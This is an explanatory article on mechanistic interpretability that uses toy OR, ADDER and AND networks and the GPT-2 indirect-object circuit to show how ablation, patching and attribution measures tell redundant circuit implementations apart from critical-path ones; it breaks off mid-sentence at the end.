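# Redundant and critical-path implementations of the same neural circuit, and how ablation tells them apart

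## Circuits, ablation and what makes a component redundant

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the individual components of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Its most common experiment is ablation, in which researchers replace one component's output with an uninformative value and run the network again to see what changes. If the behaviour under study collapses, that is good evidence that the component is important, but little or no change doesn't show that it is unimportant, because other components may be able to do the same work.

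Two language models may complete the same sentences in the same way, with the same kinds of component doing the same jobs, yet respond differently when researchers remove one such component, an attention head, from each. One model carries on almost as before because its implementation of the behaviour is redundant, while the other starts getting answers wrong because its implementation is critical-path. This difference can't be seen in the outputs of the undamaged models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar difference among several language models. In each model, it examines the five heads that score highest on a simple copying pattern, and those five heads matter on their own in only some of the models.

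### The running sum inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list as the residual stream, a running sum that every layer adds to.

The layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head "attends" to some earlier tokens, meaning that it gives them weight, and copies something from their streams into the current one. MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron) transform each token's stream separately. Both take the stream as it stands, compute something from it and add the result back in. After the last of L layers the stream is

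x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where x₀ encodes the token and its position, a is the summed output of a layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP layer. A final matrix turns this total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

Each component adds a term to the residual stream, so ablating a component is easy to define as replacing its term. But later components take the stream as input, so their terms change too. The model also normalises the stream, rescaling it before use, so losing one term changes the scale of the others. These knock-on changes cause most of the difficulty in interpreting an ablation.

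### A task with a known circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other is enough to solve the task. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the other 99.3% of the time. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still counts IOI among the most studied tasks in the field.

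Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads with seven roles. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads, the latter with help from previous-token heads, register at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers other heads' attention away from John. The remaining roles all concern the last step, writing the answer:

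- **Name-mover heads.** Three heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
- **Negative name-mover heads.** Two heads also attend to the names but write the opposite, lowering the score of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the model's mistakes less costly in training, by keeping it from being too confident.
- **Backup name-mover heads.** Eight heads do not normally move "Mary" to the output but take on that role once the name-movers are gone.

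The backups behave differently from one another even when nothing has been ablated. Four closely resemble name-movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of the clause.

### How researchers trace a circuit

The basic tool is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down into three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupt run uses a prompt that lacks the relevant signal, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has three unrelated names. In the third run, the researcher copies one component's value from one run into the other and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

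The swap can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupt value into the clean run. For example, a researcher can give a name-mover its output from the Gary and Nora sentence and check whether the model favours "Mary" less. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupt run to check whether the preference for "Mary" returns. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two methods are not symmetric, using a toy case in which a component C depends on A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising either one does nothing because the other is still corrupt. If C needs only one of them, noising A does nothing because B still carries the signal, and denoising either one restores the behaviour. A researcher who only noises components one at a time will therefore miss A and B when they are redundant.

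Wang and colleagues built up a whole circuit by starting at the output, finding the heads that acted on it directly, then finding the heads that fed those, and so on back towards the input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) turned this backward search into an algorithm, ACDC, which tests each incoming connection by patching. The circuit found depends partly on the procedure, so Bayat Makou and colleagues treat "circuit" as a working term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance.

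### What replaces the missing output

Deleting a component still requires replacing its output with some value. The usual choices give the rest of the model different inputs.

| Kind of ablation | What replaces a name-mover's output | What later components still receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Nothing from this head, not even its usual average |
| Mean | The head's average over many sentences of the same form | The fact that a name belongs here, but not which name |
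| Resample | The head's output on another sentence, such as the one about Gary and Nora | A signal for names from the wrong sentence |

A head's output equals its average plus a variation that depends on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation rather than zero ablation because later components may rely on the average as a constant. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because every IOI sentence repeats a name and an average over IOI sentences would have preserved that information.

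Even a carefully chosen average can be a value the model never produces. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. The mean is the circle's centre, which no input produces. Resampling avoids this problem for a single component because every replacement value comes from a real input, but it also brings in other information from that input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all three methods as different points on one scale of signal strength.

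The replacement value is one of six choices that define an ablation, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024). The others are the size of the units, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same six choices.

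### Measuring the damage

For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure because contributions to the stream add almost linearly to it. By contrast, an increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also ignores any component that raises both names equally. Accuracy is a cruder measure. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that accuracy cannot fall below its floor and is coarse near its ceiling. A model can therefore lose most of its margin and still get every answer right.

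An ablation also has more than one effect to measure. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the standard definitions. Let Y be the output score, and let a component's value change from z to z′:

- total effect = Y(component set to z′, everything later free to respond) − Y(original);
- direct effect = Y(component set to z′, everything else held at its original value) − Y(original).

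The direct effect of ablating a name-mover is the loss of what that head itself added to Mary's lead over John. The total effect also includes the response of every later head and MLP layer. The S-inhibition heads influence the answer through the name-movers' attention, so their influence appears in the total effect but not in the direct one. Sometimes later components change in a way that restores part of the lost effect. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes the total effect understate what the ablated component contributed.

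Losses from different ablations can be compared in the same units. Write F for a model's average logit difference and L(A) for the drop in F when researchers ablate the set A. With a single component in A, L(A) is the single-ablation effect; with two or more, it is the effect of a joint ablation. The interaction between components a and b is

L({a, b}) − L({a}) − L({b}).

If removing either head alone doesn't lower performance and removing both lowers it by 3, the interaction is +3. A positive value means that each component compensates for the other's removal.

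A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Mueller and colleagues express this as a ratio that is 0 when the circuit does no better than a model with every component ablated and 1 when it matches the full model. If the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 0 and the full model has a logit difference of 4, a circuit that reaches 3 scores 0.75.

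This test can miss redundant components, as Wang and colleagues show with a hypothetical model. Two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, run in parallel, and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only C₁ is perfectly faithful but gives half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask for completeness: the circuit and the full model M should behave similarly when any subset K of the circuit's components is removed from both. Formally, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit C. The circuit containing only C₁ fails because removing C₁ leaves it empty, while the full model still answers correctly through C₂. The number of possible subsets doubles with each added component, so in practice researchers can only sample them.

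### Two kinds of implementation

Ablation rests on an old idea, which Mueller traces to David Hume and David Lewis, that C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Philosophers have long known that this test fails in cases of overdetermination, where an effect has more than one sufficient cause. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, then the bottle still breaks when either throw is taken away. By this test, neither throw caused the breakage. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it.

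In a network, overdetermination corresponds to copies that are always active and whose output saturates, so one copy is enough. Preemption corresponds to a backup, a component whose contribution grows when another is removed. A dormant backup has no measurable effect until then. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines backups relative to a primary set, the components that carry the behaviour in the undamaged model and whose removal is being studied. For IOI, these are the three name-movers. A counterweight can produce similar ablation results without any spare copy. It opposes another component's signal in the undamaged model, and the opposition disappears when that signal is removed.

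A set S implements a behaviour redundantly if L({s}) is small for every component s in S, but L(S) is large enough that the behaviour is destroyed. The implementation is critical-path if L({s}) is that large for at least one s in S. Many real cases will fall in between. Mueller notes that when several causes in a network push in the same direction, their effects usually add, so removing any one of them weakens the behaviour but doesn't destroy it.

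The labels "redundant" and "critical-path" describe a set of components relative to a task, a metric and a kind of ablation. Changing any of these can change which label applies.

Components overlap more on narrow tasks. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both feeding a component that predicts country names. The two neurons look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a broader set shows the difference between them. Wang and colleagues likewise thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but considered redundancy more plausible within a small part of a model's behavior.

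The measured effect of an ablation depends on the metric. If an ablation cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 on every sentence, most of the behaviour is gone by that measure, but accuracy is unchanged because the difference is still positive.

The kind of ablation matters just as much. If later components need only a head's average output, zero ablation can make the head look critical, while mean ablation can make it look unnecessary. Miller and colleagues make the more general point that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. The size of the ablated unit also matters, because two redundant heads in the same layer become a single critical component when the whole layer is ablated.

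### What counts as the same pathways

The opening puzzle supposed that both models work the same way inside. Two models share their pathways when they have the same components in the same roles, with the same connections between them. Their weights, the numbers fixed in training, need not match. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, which changes the weights without changing the computation or the model's behaviour.

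Roles are a better basis for comparison. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token last time, and raises that token's score. This test applies to any head in any model, regardless of its weights or layer.

Even if their components have the same roles and connections, the two models can differ in the strength of each connection and in the input level at which a later component starts to respond. Such a difference may not affect the output until an upstream component is removed.

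## A worked example: same outputs, same wiring, different response to damage

Three very small networks are enough to show how matching pathways can respond differently to the same damage. Each takes an input x that is either 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy the input, so a = b = x, and an output unit combines their values in one of three ways:

- OR: y = min(1, a + b)
- ADDER: y = (a + b)/2
- AND: y = max(0, a + b − 1)

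In all three networks, A, B and the output equal x, whether x is 0 or 1. The wiring is also the same in each network. The input feeds A and B, which both feed the output. A researcher who recorded every value inside the undamaged networks for both inputs would get three identical tables.

Zeroing components while x is 1 separates the networks:

| Network | Loss from zeroing A | Loss from zeroing B | Loss from zeroing both | Interaction |
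|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The OR network is redundant, the AND network is critical-path, and the ADDER network loses exactly half its output with each component removed. The interaction is negative for AND because removing A already destroys the whole output, so removing B as well has no further effect.

Each network's output depends only on the sum a + b. The three formulas agree when the sum is 0 or 2, and the undamaged networks never produce any other sum because A and B always match. Zeroing A changes a sum of 2 to 1, and the outputs are then 1, 0.5 and 0. No input to the undamaged networks produces that sum, so their input-output data could not have shown how they would respond to it.

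The example doesn't depend on the inputs being 0 or 1. For any x that isn't negative, the larger of a and b, their mean and the smaller of the two are all equal to x. Zeroing A then costs 0, x/2 and x. All three versions can even share one design, y = a + h, where h is an extra unit that compares A with B. Write ReLU(t) for a function that returns t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

- h = ReLU(b − a) gives the maximum,
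- h = (b − a)/2 gives the mean,
- h = −ReLU(a − b) gives the minimum.

In an undamaged network, A and B match, so the unit h is 0 on every input in all three versions. The redundant and critical-path implementations differ only in h.

The replacement value matters even in this example. If half the inputs are 0 and half are 1, mean ablation sets a component to 0.5. Mean-ablating both A and B still gives a sum of 1, so the AND network loses everything but the OR network is unaffected. A joint ablation can therefore miss redundancy if the replacement values still carry enough signal.

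### How a running sum produces gates

Attention heads and MLP layers only add to the residual stream, and addition alone gives an ADDER. The other two patterns need a nonlinearity downstream. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) proves that a component doesn't interact with the paths that bypass it when everything downstream is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant). When the downstream function is nonlinear, the size of the interaction depends on how much the component and the bypass each change and how sharply the function curves over that range. The same reasoning applies to A and B. The OR formula flattens as the sum grows, so the second component adds less than the first, while the AND formula steepens, so the second adds more.

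Vaidyanathan and colleagues also looked for interactions in transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns hand-written programs into transformer weights. In 99 of 129 programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so most effects are additive. Researchers who test their methods only on such models will rarely encounter the problem that the OR network illustrates.

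MLP layers are the simplest of several sources of curvature in trained transformers. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built gates in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, each of which outputs a constant. When both constants are 1 and s is the sum of the heads' outputs, an MLP that computes ReLU(s − 1) gives an AND, and one that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s) gives an OR. These are the AND and OR formulas above, written with ReLU. In the OR case, a fixed bias sets the output to 1, and the ReLU unit subtracts from it only when the sum drops below 1.

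Smooth functions can produce nearly the same contrast. Mueller gives the example of a neuron whose response levels off, as a logistic curve does, so that either of two inputs brings it close to its maximum. Suppose A and B each add 10 to the input of a logistic neuron when active. If the neuron's bias is −5, its output is about 1.00 when both are active and 0.99 when only one is. If the bias is −15, its output is 0.99 when both are active and 0.01 when only one is. Changing the bias turns a redundant implementation into a critical-path one but changes the undamaged output by less than 0.01.

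Attention produces gates in another way. A head calculates a score for each earlier token, and softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens that carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. Ablating either of the first two scores moves the weight to the other token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Ablating both moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. The head therefore acts as an OR gate when the scores are ablated before softmax, but zeroing either of the first two weights after softmax leaves an output of 0.5, as in the ADDER network.

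The attention scores behave more like AND gates. Each score is the product of a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one, so it is zero if either is zero. The same head can therefore be critical-path in how it computes one score and redundant in how it combines several.

Normalisation couples all the components at once, because the model divides the whole stream by a factor proportional to its size. Let S be that factor before an ablation and S′ the factor afterwards. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in the right answer's logit when nothing else downstream responds:

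change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, which makes S/S′ greater than 1 and amplifies everything that remains. For example, with an original logit of 15, a head contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output.

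### What noising and denoising find in each gate

Chen and colleagues define the three gates by how a receiving component depends on the components that feed it. In an AND gate the receiver needs all of its senders, in an OR gate it needs at least one, and in an ADDER gate the senders' contributions add up. From these definitions they derive which members of a gate a researcher can find by patching one connection at a time. The three networks can be put through both tests, with x = 1 as the clean run and x = 0 as the corrupt run:

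| Network | Noising A lowers a clean output of 1 by | Denoising A raises a corrupt output of 0 by |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1 | 0 |

The proofs for OR and AND gates follow the reasoning of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case. Noising misses the members of an OR gate, and denoising misses the members of an AND gate. Both methods find both members of an ADDER gate, because each sender has its own effect regardless of the other.

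*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches the OR result from a more general model of components writing into the residual stream. It constructs matched pairs for which patching any single carrier of the signal is sufficient and ablating any single carrier is harmless. A researcher would therefore call every carrier important after running only the patching test, but none important after running only the ablation test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that the gap between the two tests, the noising effect minus the denoising effect, equals the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it. For A, the gap is −1 in the OR network, 0 in the ADDER and +1 in the AND. Their sign convention is the reverse of the first table's, but the quantity is the same because B is the only bypass.

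An automated search can do slightly better than noising connections one at a time. ACDC, which searches backwards from the output, leaves a connection corrupted if corrupting it has little effect. In the OR network, corrupting A doesn't change the output, so ACDC discards it. Corrupting B as well makes the output collapse, so ACDC keeps B. The search therefore recovers one branch of the gate, either A or B, depending on which it tests first.

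The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate, because a second one would make the circuit larger without improving its output. Chen and colleagues define the smallest complete circuit as the smallest one whose removal from the full model destroys the behaviour. That circuit needs every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate.

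Chen and colleagues define completeness more weakly than Wang and colleagues did for the IOI circuit. In the AND network, removing A alone destroys the output, so a circuit containing only A is complete by Chen and colleagues' definition. It fails Wang and colleagues' test, which includes the case where nothing has been removed. In that case, the circuit outputs 0 while the full network outputs 1.

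Because the two tests fail on different gates, Chen and colleagues combine them to sort connections. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER. They also apply the rule to GPT-2 small, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reuses it to study how further training changes a language model's circuits.

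The sorting rule depends on the threshold the researcher sets for counting an effect. With a threshold of 0.6 for noising and 0.4 for denoising, the ADDER network's connections pass only the denoising test, and the rule mislabels them as OR. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by making the two circuits the same size.

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of the three gates, but a single receiver may not behave like any of them, and changing the threshold does not solve this problem. Suppose an output needs at least two of three components to be active, which two ReLU units can implement as ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2). Noising one component leaves two active and changes nothing. Denoising one component leaves two inactive and also changes nothing. Neither test finds any of the three, although removing two of them together destroys the output. This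 rule is equivalent to an OR of three ANDs, but the network has no separate components for those ANDs that patching could find.

### Two causes at once, or one cause and a backup

The OR pattern can come from overdetermination, as when both rocks hit the bottle together, or from preemption, as when Suzy's rock gets there first. The simplest model of the rock-throwing story has one variable for each throw, ST and BT, and one for the bottle shattering, BS. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) writes it as BS = max(BT, ST), the same formula as the maximum network above. The two throws play identical roles in this formula, so it can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption.

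*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) adds variables for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle (SH) and Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact (BH):

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

The bottle shatters under the same combinations of throws as before, so the two models agree on every outcome. But the second model has an intermediate step, BH, which is 0 when both children throw and 1 when only Billy does. *Causes and Explanations* gives an alternative without extra steps, in which BS has three values: unbroken, broken by Suzy's rock, or broken by Billy's.

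This extra structure lets us identify Suzy's throw as a cause. If only her throw is removed, the bottle still shatters, so *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) holds BH at its actual value of 0 and then removes her throw. The bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. No comparable condition makes Billy's throw a cause, because his rock never reached the bottle.

The corresponding procedure in a neural network is to measure the direct effect while holding later components fixed. In the maximum network, y = a + ReLU(b − a), the ReLU unit corresponds to BH. If A is set to zero and the ReLU unit can change, the unit rises from 0 to x and the output stays the same. If the unit is also held at 0, the output falls to 0. A large direct effect with little or no total effect is a sign of preemption.

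Overdetermination gives no such sign. In the original OR network, y = min(1, a + b), B has the same value before and after A is ablated, so freezing B at its pre-ablation value makes no difference. Only ablating A and B together reveals that either contributes to the output.

Mueller argues that this makes preemption easier to find. Once researchers know one important component, they can ablate it and check whether others start to matter. With overdetermination they have no such starting point, and they may have to search over sets of components. He also writes that simple ablation would discover the first component in a case of preemption, but that is true only if its backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, removing the first component has zero total effect, just as the bottle still breaks if Suzy doesn't throw.

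### Do language models contain interchangeable components?

Constructed networks show that exact redundancy is possible, but they don't show that it is common. Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. There were already examples of preemption, such as the backup name-movers in GPT-2 small. But if effects usually add up, as he argued, most apparent copies are ADDERs, and ordinary ablation can find each of them.

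Later evidence has weakened this caution. Edin and colleagues looked for attention scores that behave as in their three-token example, counting a case when several tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal influence on the output. They found such cases in every input they examined, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. When they ablated the two largest scores in these cases together, the effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. This is simultaneous redundancy in language models, but it is between attention scores within a head, and it doesn't follow that whole heads are interchangeable. By 2026, Mueller and colleagues' *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* described both overdetermination and preemption as likely to be frequent.

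*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar pattern between individual units in a language model whose feed-forward (MLP) layers consist of explicit logical operations. Ablating a single unit that distinguishes function words from content words had a negligible effect on next-token predictions, changing them by less than 0.001 nats. Ablating a whole block of units did more damage than the sum of the separate ablations. The paper recommends ablating the direction in which many units write the same feature instead of ablating units one by one. Because these layers differ from the MLPs in ordinary language models, the result is only suggestive for those models.

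The block ablation is more informative than the single ablations, because an ADDER with many members would also show a tiny single-ablation effect. If a thousand components each supply a thousandth of the output, removing any one of them lowers the output by 0.001 and removing all of them lowers it by 1. This ADDER fits the definition of a redundant implementation because the behaviour survives any single ablation, but no component makes up for the loss of another and the interaction is zero. In the OR network, by contrast, the joint loss far exceeds the sum of the single losses.

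### A dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup, the extreme case of preemption, can be indistinguishable from a component that does nothing when researchers measure each component separately in the undamaged model. Their proof covers any score that depends only on a component's activation, the effect of ablating it alone, and the output's derivative with respect to that activation.

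A minimal instance needs three components, each with a value of 1. Let q be the primary component, b its backup and n a component that isn't connected to the output:

y = q + (1 − q)b.

While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is 0, so the backup b contributes nothing, even though it is active (its value is 1).

| Components set to zero | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| n | 1 |
| q | 1 |
| q and n | 1 |
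| q and b | 0 |

In the undamaged network, b and n have the same activation, and zeroing either of them leaves the output at 1. The derivative of the output with respect to b is 1 − q, which is 0, and the derivative with respect to n is also 0. Every score of the kind Gong and colleagues describe must therefore rank b and n equally. Once q is ablated, zeroing b lowers the output by 1, while zeroing n doesn't change it. The increase in b's effect, from 0 to 1, equals the interaction between q and b.

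Multiplied out, the formula becomes y = q + b − qb, which is symmetric in q and b. Zeroing q alone leaves the output unchanged too, and the derivative with respect to q is also 0. The relation between these values and the output therefore doesn't show that q is the primary component and b the backup. In Gong and colleagues' method, the researcher makes that distinction by choosing the primary set in advance.

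The proposition establishes only that such a case exists, not that real backups are like this, and its conditions are narrow. It excludes measurements on pairs of components, which would reveal the backup even in the undamaged network, because the derivative with respect to b falls as q rises, while the derivative with respect to n is 0 for every q. The proof also uses a single input. If q, b and n all copy an input x, then at x = 0 the derivative with respect to b is 1 and the derivative with respect to n is still 0. Denoising b at that input would restore the output, while denoising n would not. But a researcher who uses only IOI sentences has no such input, because they all contain the signal that drives the name-movers.

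Backups in language models are also usually imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare them to OR gates that lose part of the signal, and cite McGrath and colleagues' finding that the replacement recovers about 0.7 of what was lost. Changing the formula to y = q + 0.7(1 − q)b reproduces this. Zeroing q now lowers y by 0.3, zeroing b still has no effect, and zeroing both lowers y by 1. Single ablation would detect the primary component but measure less than a third of its contribution, and it would miss the backup.

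## What each importance measure says about the same three networks

Besides ablating a component by itself, researchers score its importance by restoring it in a corrupted run, measuring the slope of the output, or dividing the total effect into shares. These measures give conflicting scores for component A in the OR, ADDER and AND networks, although the undamaged networks behave identically. The table gives A's score on each measure when x is 1. The corrupted run uses x = 0, where A, B and the output are all 0, so noising A has the same effect as zeroing it.

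| Measure | How to calculate it | OR | ADDER | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Fall in the output when only A goes to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Restoring A alone | Rise in the output when A goes to 1 and B stays at 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient | Slope of the output for a tiny change in A, with A and B at 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | A's average effect over both orders of removing A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
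| Integrated gradients | Average slope for A while A and B rise together from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of A and B | Joint loss minus the two single losses | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The gradient matches the single-ablation score because the output changes at a constant rate as A falls from 1 to 0 with B still at 1. In the corrupt run, the gradients are 1, 0.5 and 0, which match the scores for restoring A alone.

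The first two rows differ by the interaction, as in the earlier comparison of noising and denoising. The Shapley value adds half the interaction to the single-ablation effect, so it lies halfway between the two rows. In the AND network, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Noising and zeroing agree here only because the corrupt value happens to be 0. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) states that, for components that add separate terms to a linear output, patching a component changes the output by the difference between its contributions on two inputs, while deleting it changes the output by its whole contribution on one input. Neither effect limits the size of the other. For example, if a component contributes 5 on both inputs, patching it has no effect and deleting it lowers the output by 5. If it contributes 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupt one, patching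 the clean value into the corrupt run raises the output by 3, while deleting the component from the corrupt run changes nothing.

### Why fair shares hide the difference

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members. In a network, a component's Shapley value is how much the output falls when that component is removed, averaged over every order in which all the components can be removed one at a time. In the OR network, removing A lowers the output by 1 if B is already gone, and otherwise has no effect. In the AND network, removing A lowers the output by 1 only if B is still there. A is removed before B in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both networks.

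These shares are fair in that they follow two rules: they add up to the loss from removing everything, and interchangeable components get equal shares. Single-ablation effects don't always add up to that loss. A's and B's effects sum to 0 in the OR network and 2 in the AND network, although the output can only fall by 1. But A and B are interchangeable in all three networks, and removing both always lowers the output by 1. Any measure that follows both rules therefore gives each of them 0.5 in every network, so it can't distinguish a redundant implementation from a critical-path one in this example.

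With integrated gradients, the average slope for A is 0.5 in both the OR and AND networks when A and B rise together. The OR network's output climbs during the first half of the rise and then stays flat, while the AND network's output stays flat for the first half and then climbs. If A rises alone with B already at 1, the result is the same as single ablation.

Averaging can detect a dormant backup, which single ablation misses. In the earlier example with a primary component q, a backup b and an unconnected component n, single ablation gave both b and n a score of 0. The Shapley value of b is 0.5, because half of the removal orders take q out before b, while the value of n is still 0. A Shapley value can therefore show that a component takes part in a behaviour, but not whether the behaviour would continue without it.

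*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) estimates effects by patching random sets of components, including each component with probability p. A component's score is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. For A, the expected score is p in the OR network, 0.5 in the ADDER and 1 − p in the AND. A small p approximates single ablation, and a p near 1 approximates restoring A alone. The compromise between them, p = 0.5, again gives the three networks the same score. Kramár and colleagues assume that effects are roughly additive, and show that the estimate is unbiased if there are no interactions.

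Direct contributions also fail to distinguish the three networks, but for a different reason. The networks can share the design y = a + h and differ only in the comparison unit h. A's direct contribution is 1 in every version because the measure holds h at 0, its value in the undamaged network. B's direct contribution is always 0, even in the AND version, where removing B destroys the output. Kramár and colleagues point out that direct effects are easy to calculate for every component at once, but miss components that affect the answer only through other components. For instance, components at earlier token positions have no direct effect on the next-token prediction.

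### Splitting a joint ablation into interactions

The interaction between A and B is the simplest case of a general formula. As before, L(M) is the loss from ablating a set M, and it is 0 for the empty set. The interaction of a set T is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) L(R), summed over every subset R of T,

where |T| is the number of components in T. For one component this is the single-ablation effect, and for two it is the interaction in the table. For three components it is the triple loss, minus the three pair losses, plus the three single losses. Adding the interactions back together recovers the joint loss exactly:

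L(M) = Σ I(T), summed over every non-empty subset T of M.

Gong and colleagues apply this formula to the model's full set of logits, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the equivalent result for patching several components at once. The formula holds for any network because it only reorganises the measured losses. It also shows that Shapley values lose information by dividing each interaction equally among its components.

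Two networks with three components each show why examining pairs of components may not be enough. Any single component can produce the whole output in the first network, while the second needs at least two.

| Components needed | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing two | Loss from removing three | Interaction of each pair | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
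| Any two of three | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −2 |

In the first network, ablating any single component or any pair has no effect, so a researcher will detect the redundancy only by ablating all three components together.

Testing every larger set soon becomes impractical, but Gong and colleagues prove a result that avoids it. Suppose S is the primary set and u is another component. After S is gone, removing u costs a further L(S ∪ {u}) − L(S). Gong and colleagues show that

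[L(S ∪ {u}) − L(S)] − L({u}) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over every non-empty subset R of S.

The left side is the change in u's effect when S is removed. The right side is the sum of the interactions of every order that link u to members of S. A researcher can therefore measure the sum without measuring each term. In the network that works with any one of three components, removing two of them raises the third one's effect from 0 to 1, and the whole increase comes from the three-way interaction.

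The result is a sum, so its terms can cancel. In the network that needs two of its three components, removing two already destroys the output, so the third one's effect stays at 0. The two pair interactions of +1 offset the three-way interaction of −2. Removing only one component makes each of the other two critical. The measure can therefore miss a component that provides backup, depending on which components are in the primary set.

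Gong and colleagues turn the result into a score called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The score is the size of a component's effect on the logits after the primary set is removed, minus the size of its effect before. Size is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the undamaged model's probabilities, so a researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer. Because the score uses only the magnitudes of the two effects, it can miss a change of sign. If a component's effect along one direction in the logits switched from −1 to +1, the interactions would sum to +2 but the score would be 0.

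### How the metric can create redundancy

All these measures depend on how the researcher scores the output. Suppose two heads each add 2 to a logit difference of 4, and no other component responds when one is missing. On the logit difference, this is an ADDER. With only two possible answers and a logit difference d, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and the picture changes:

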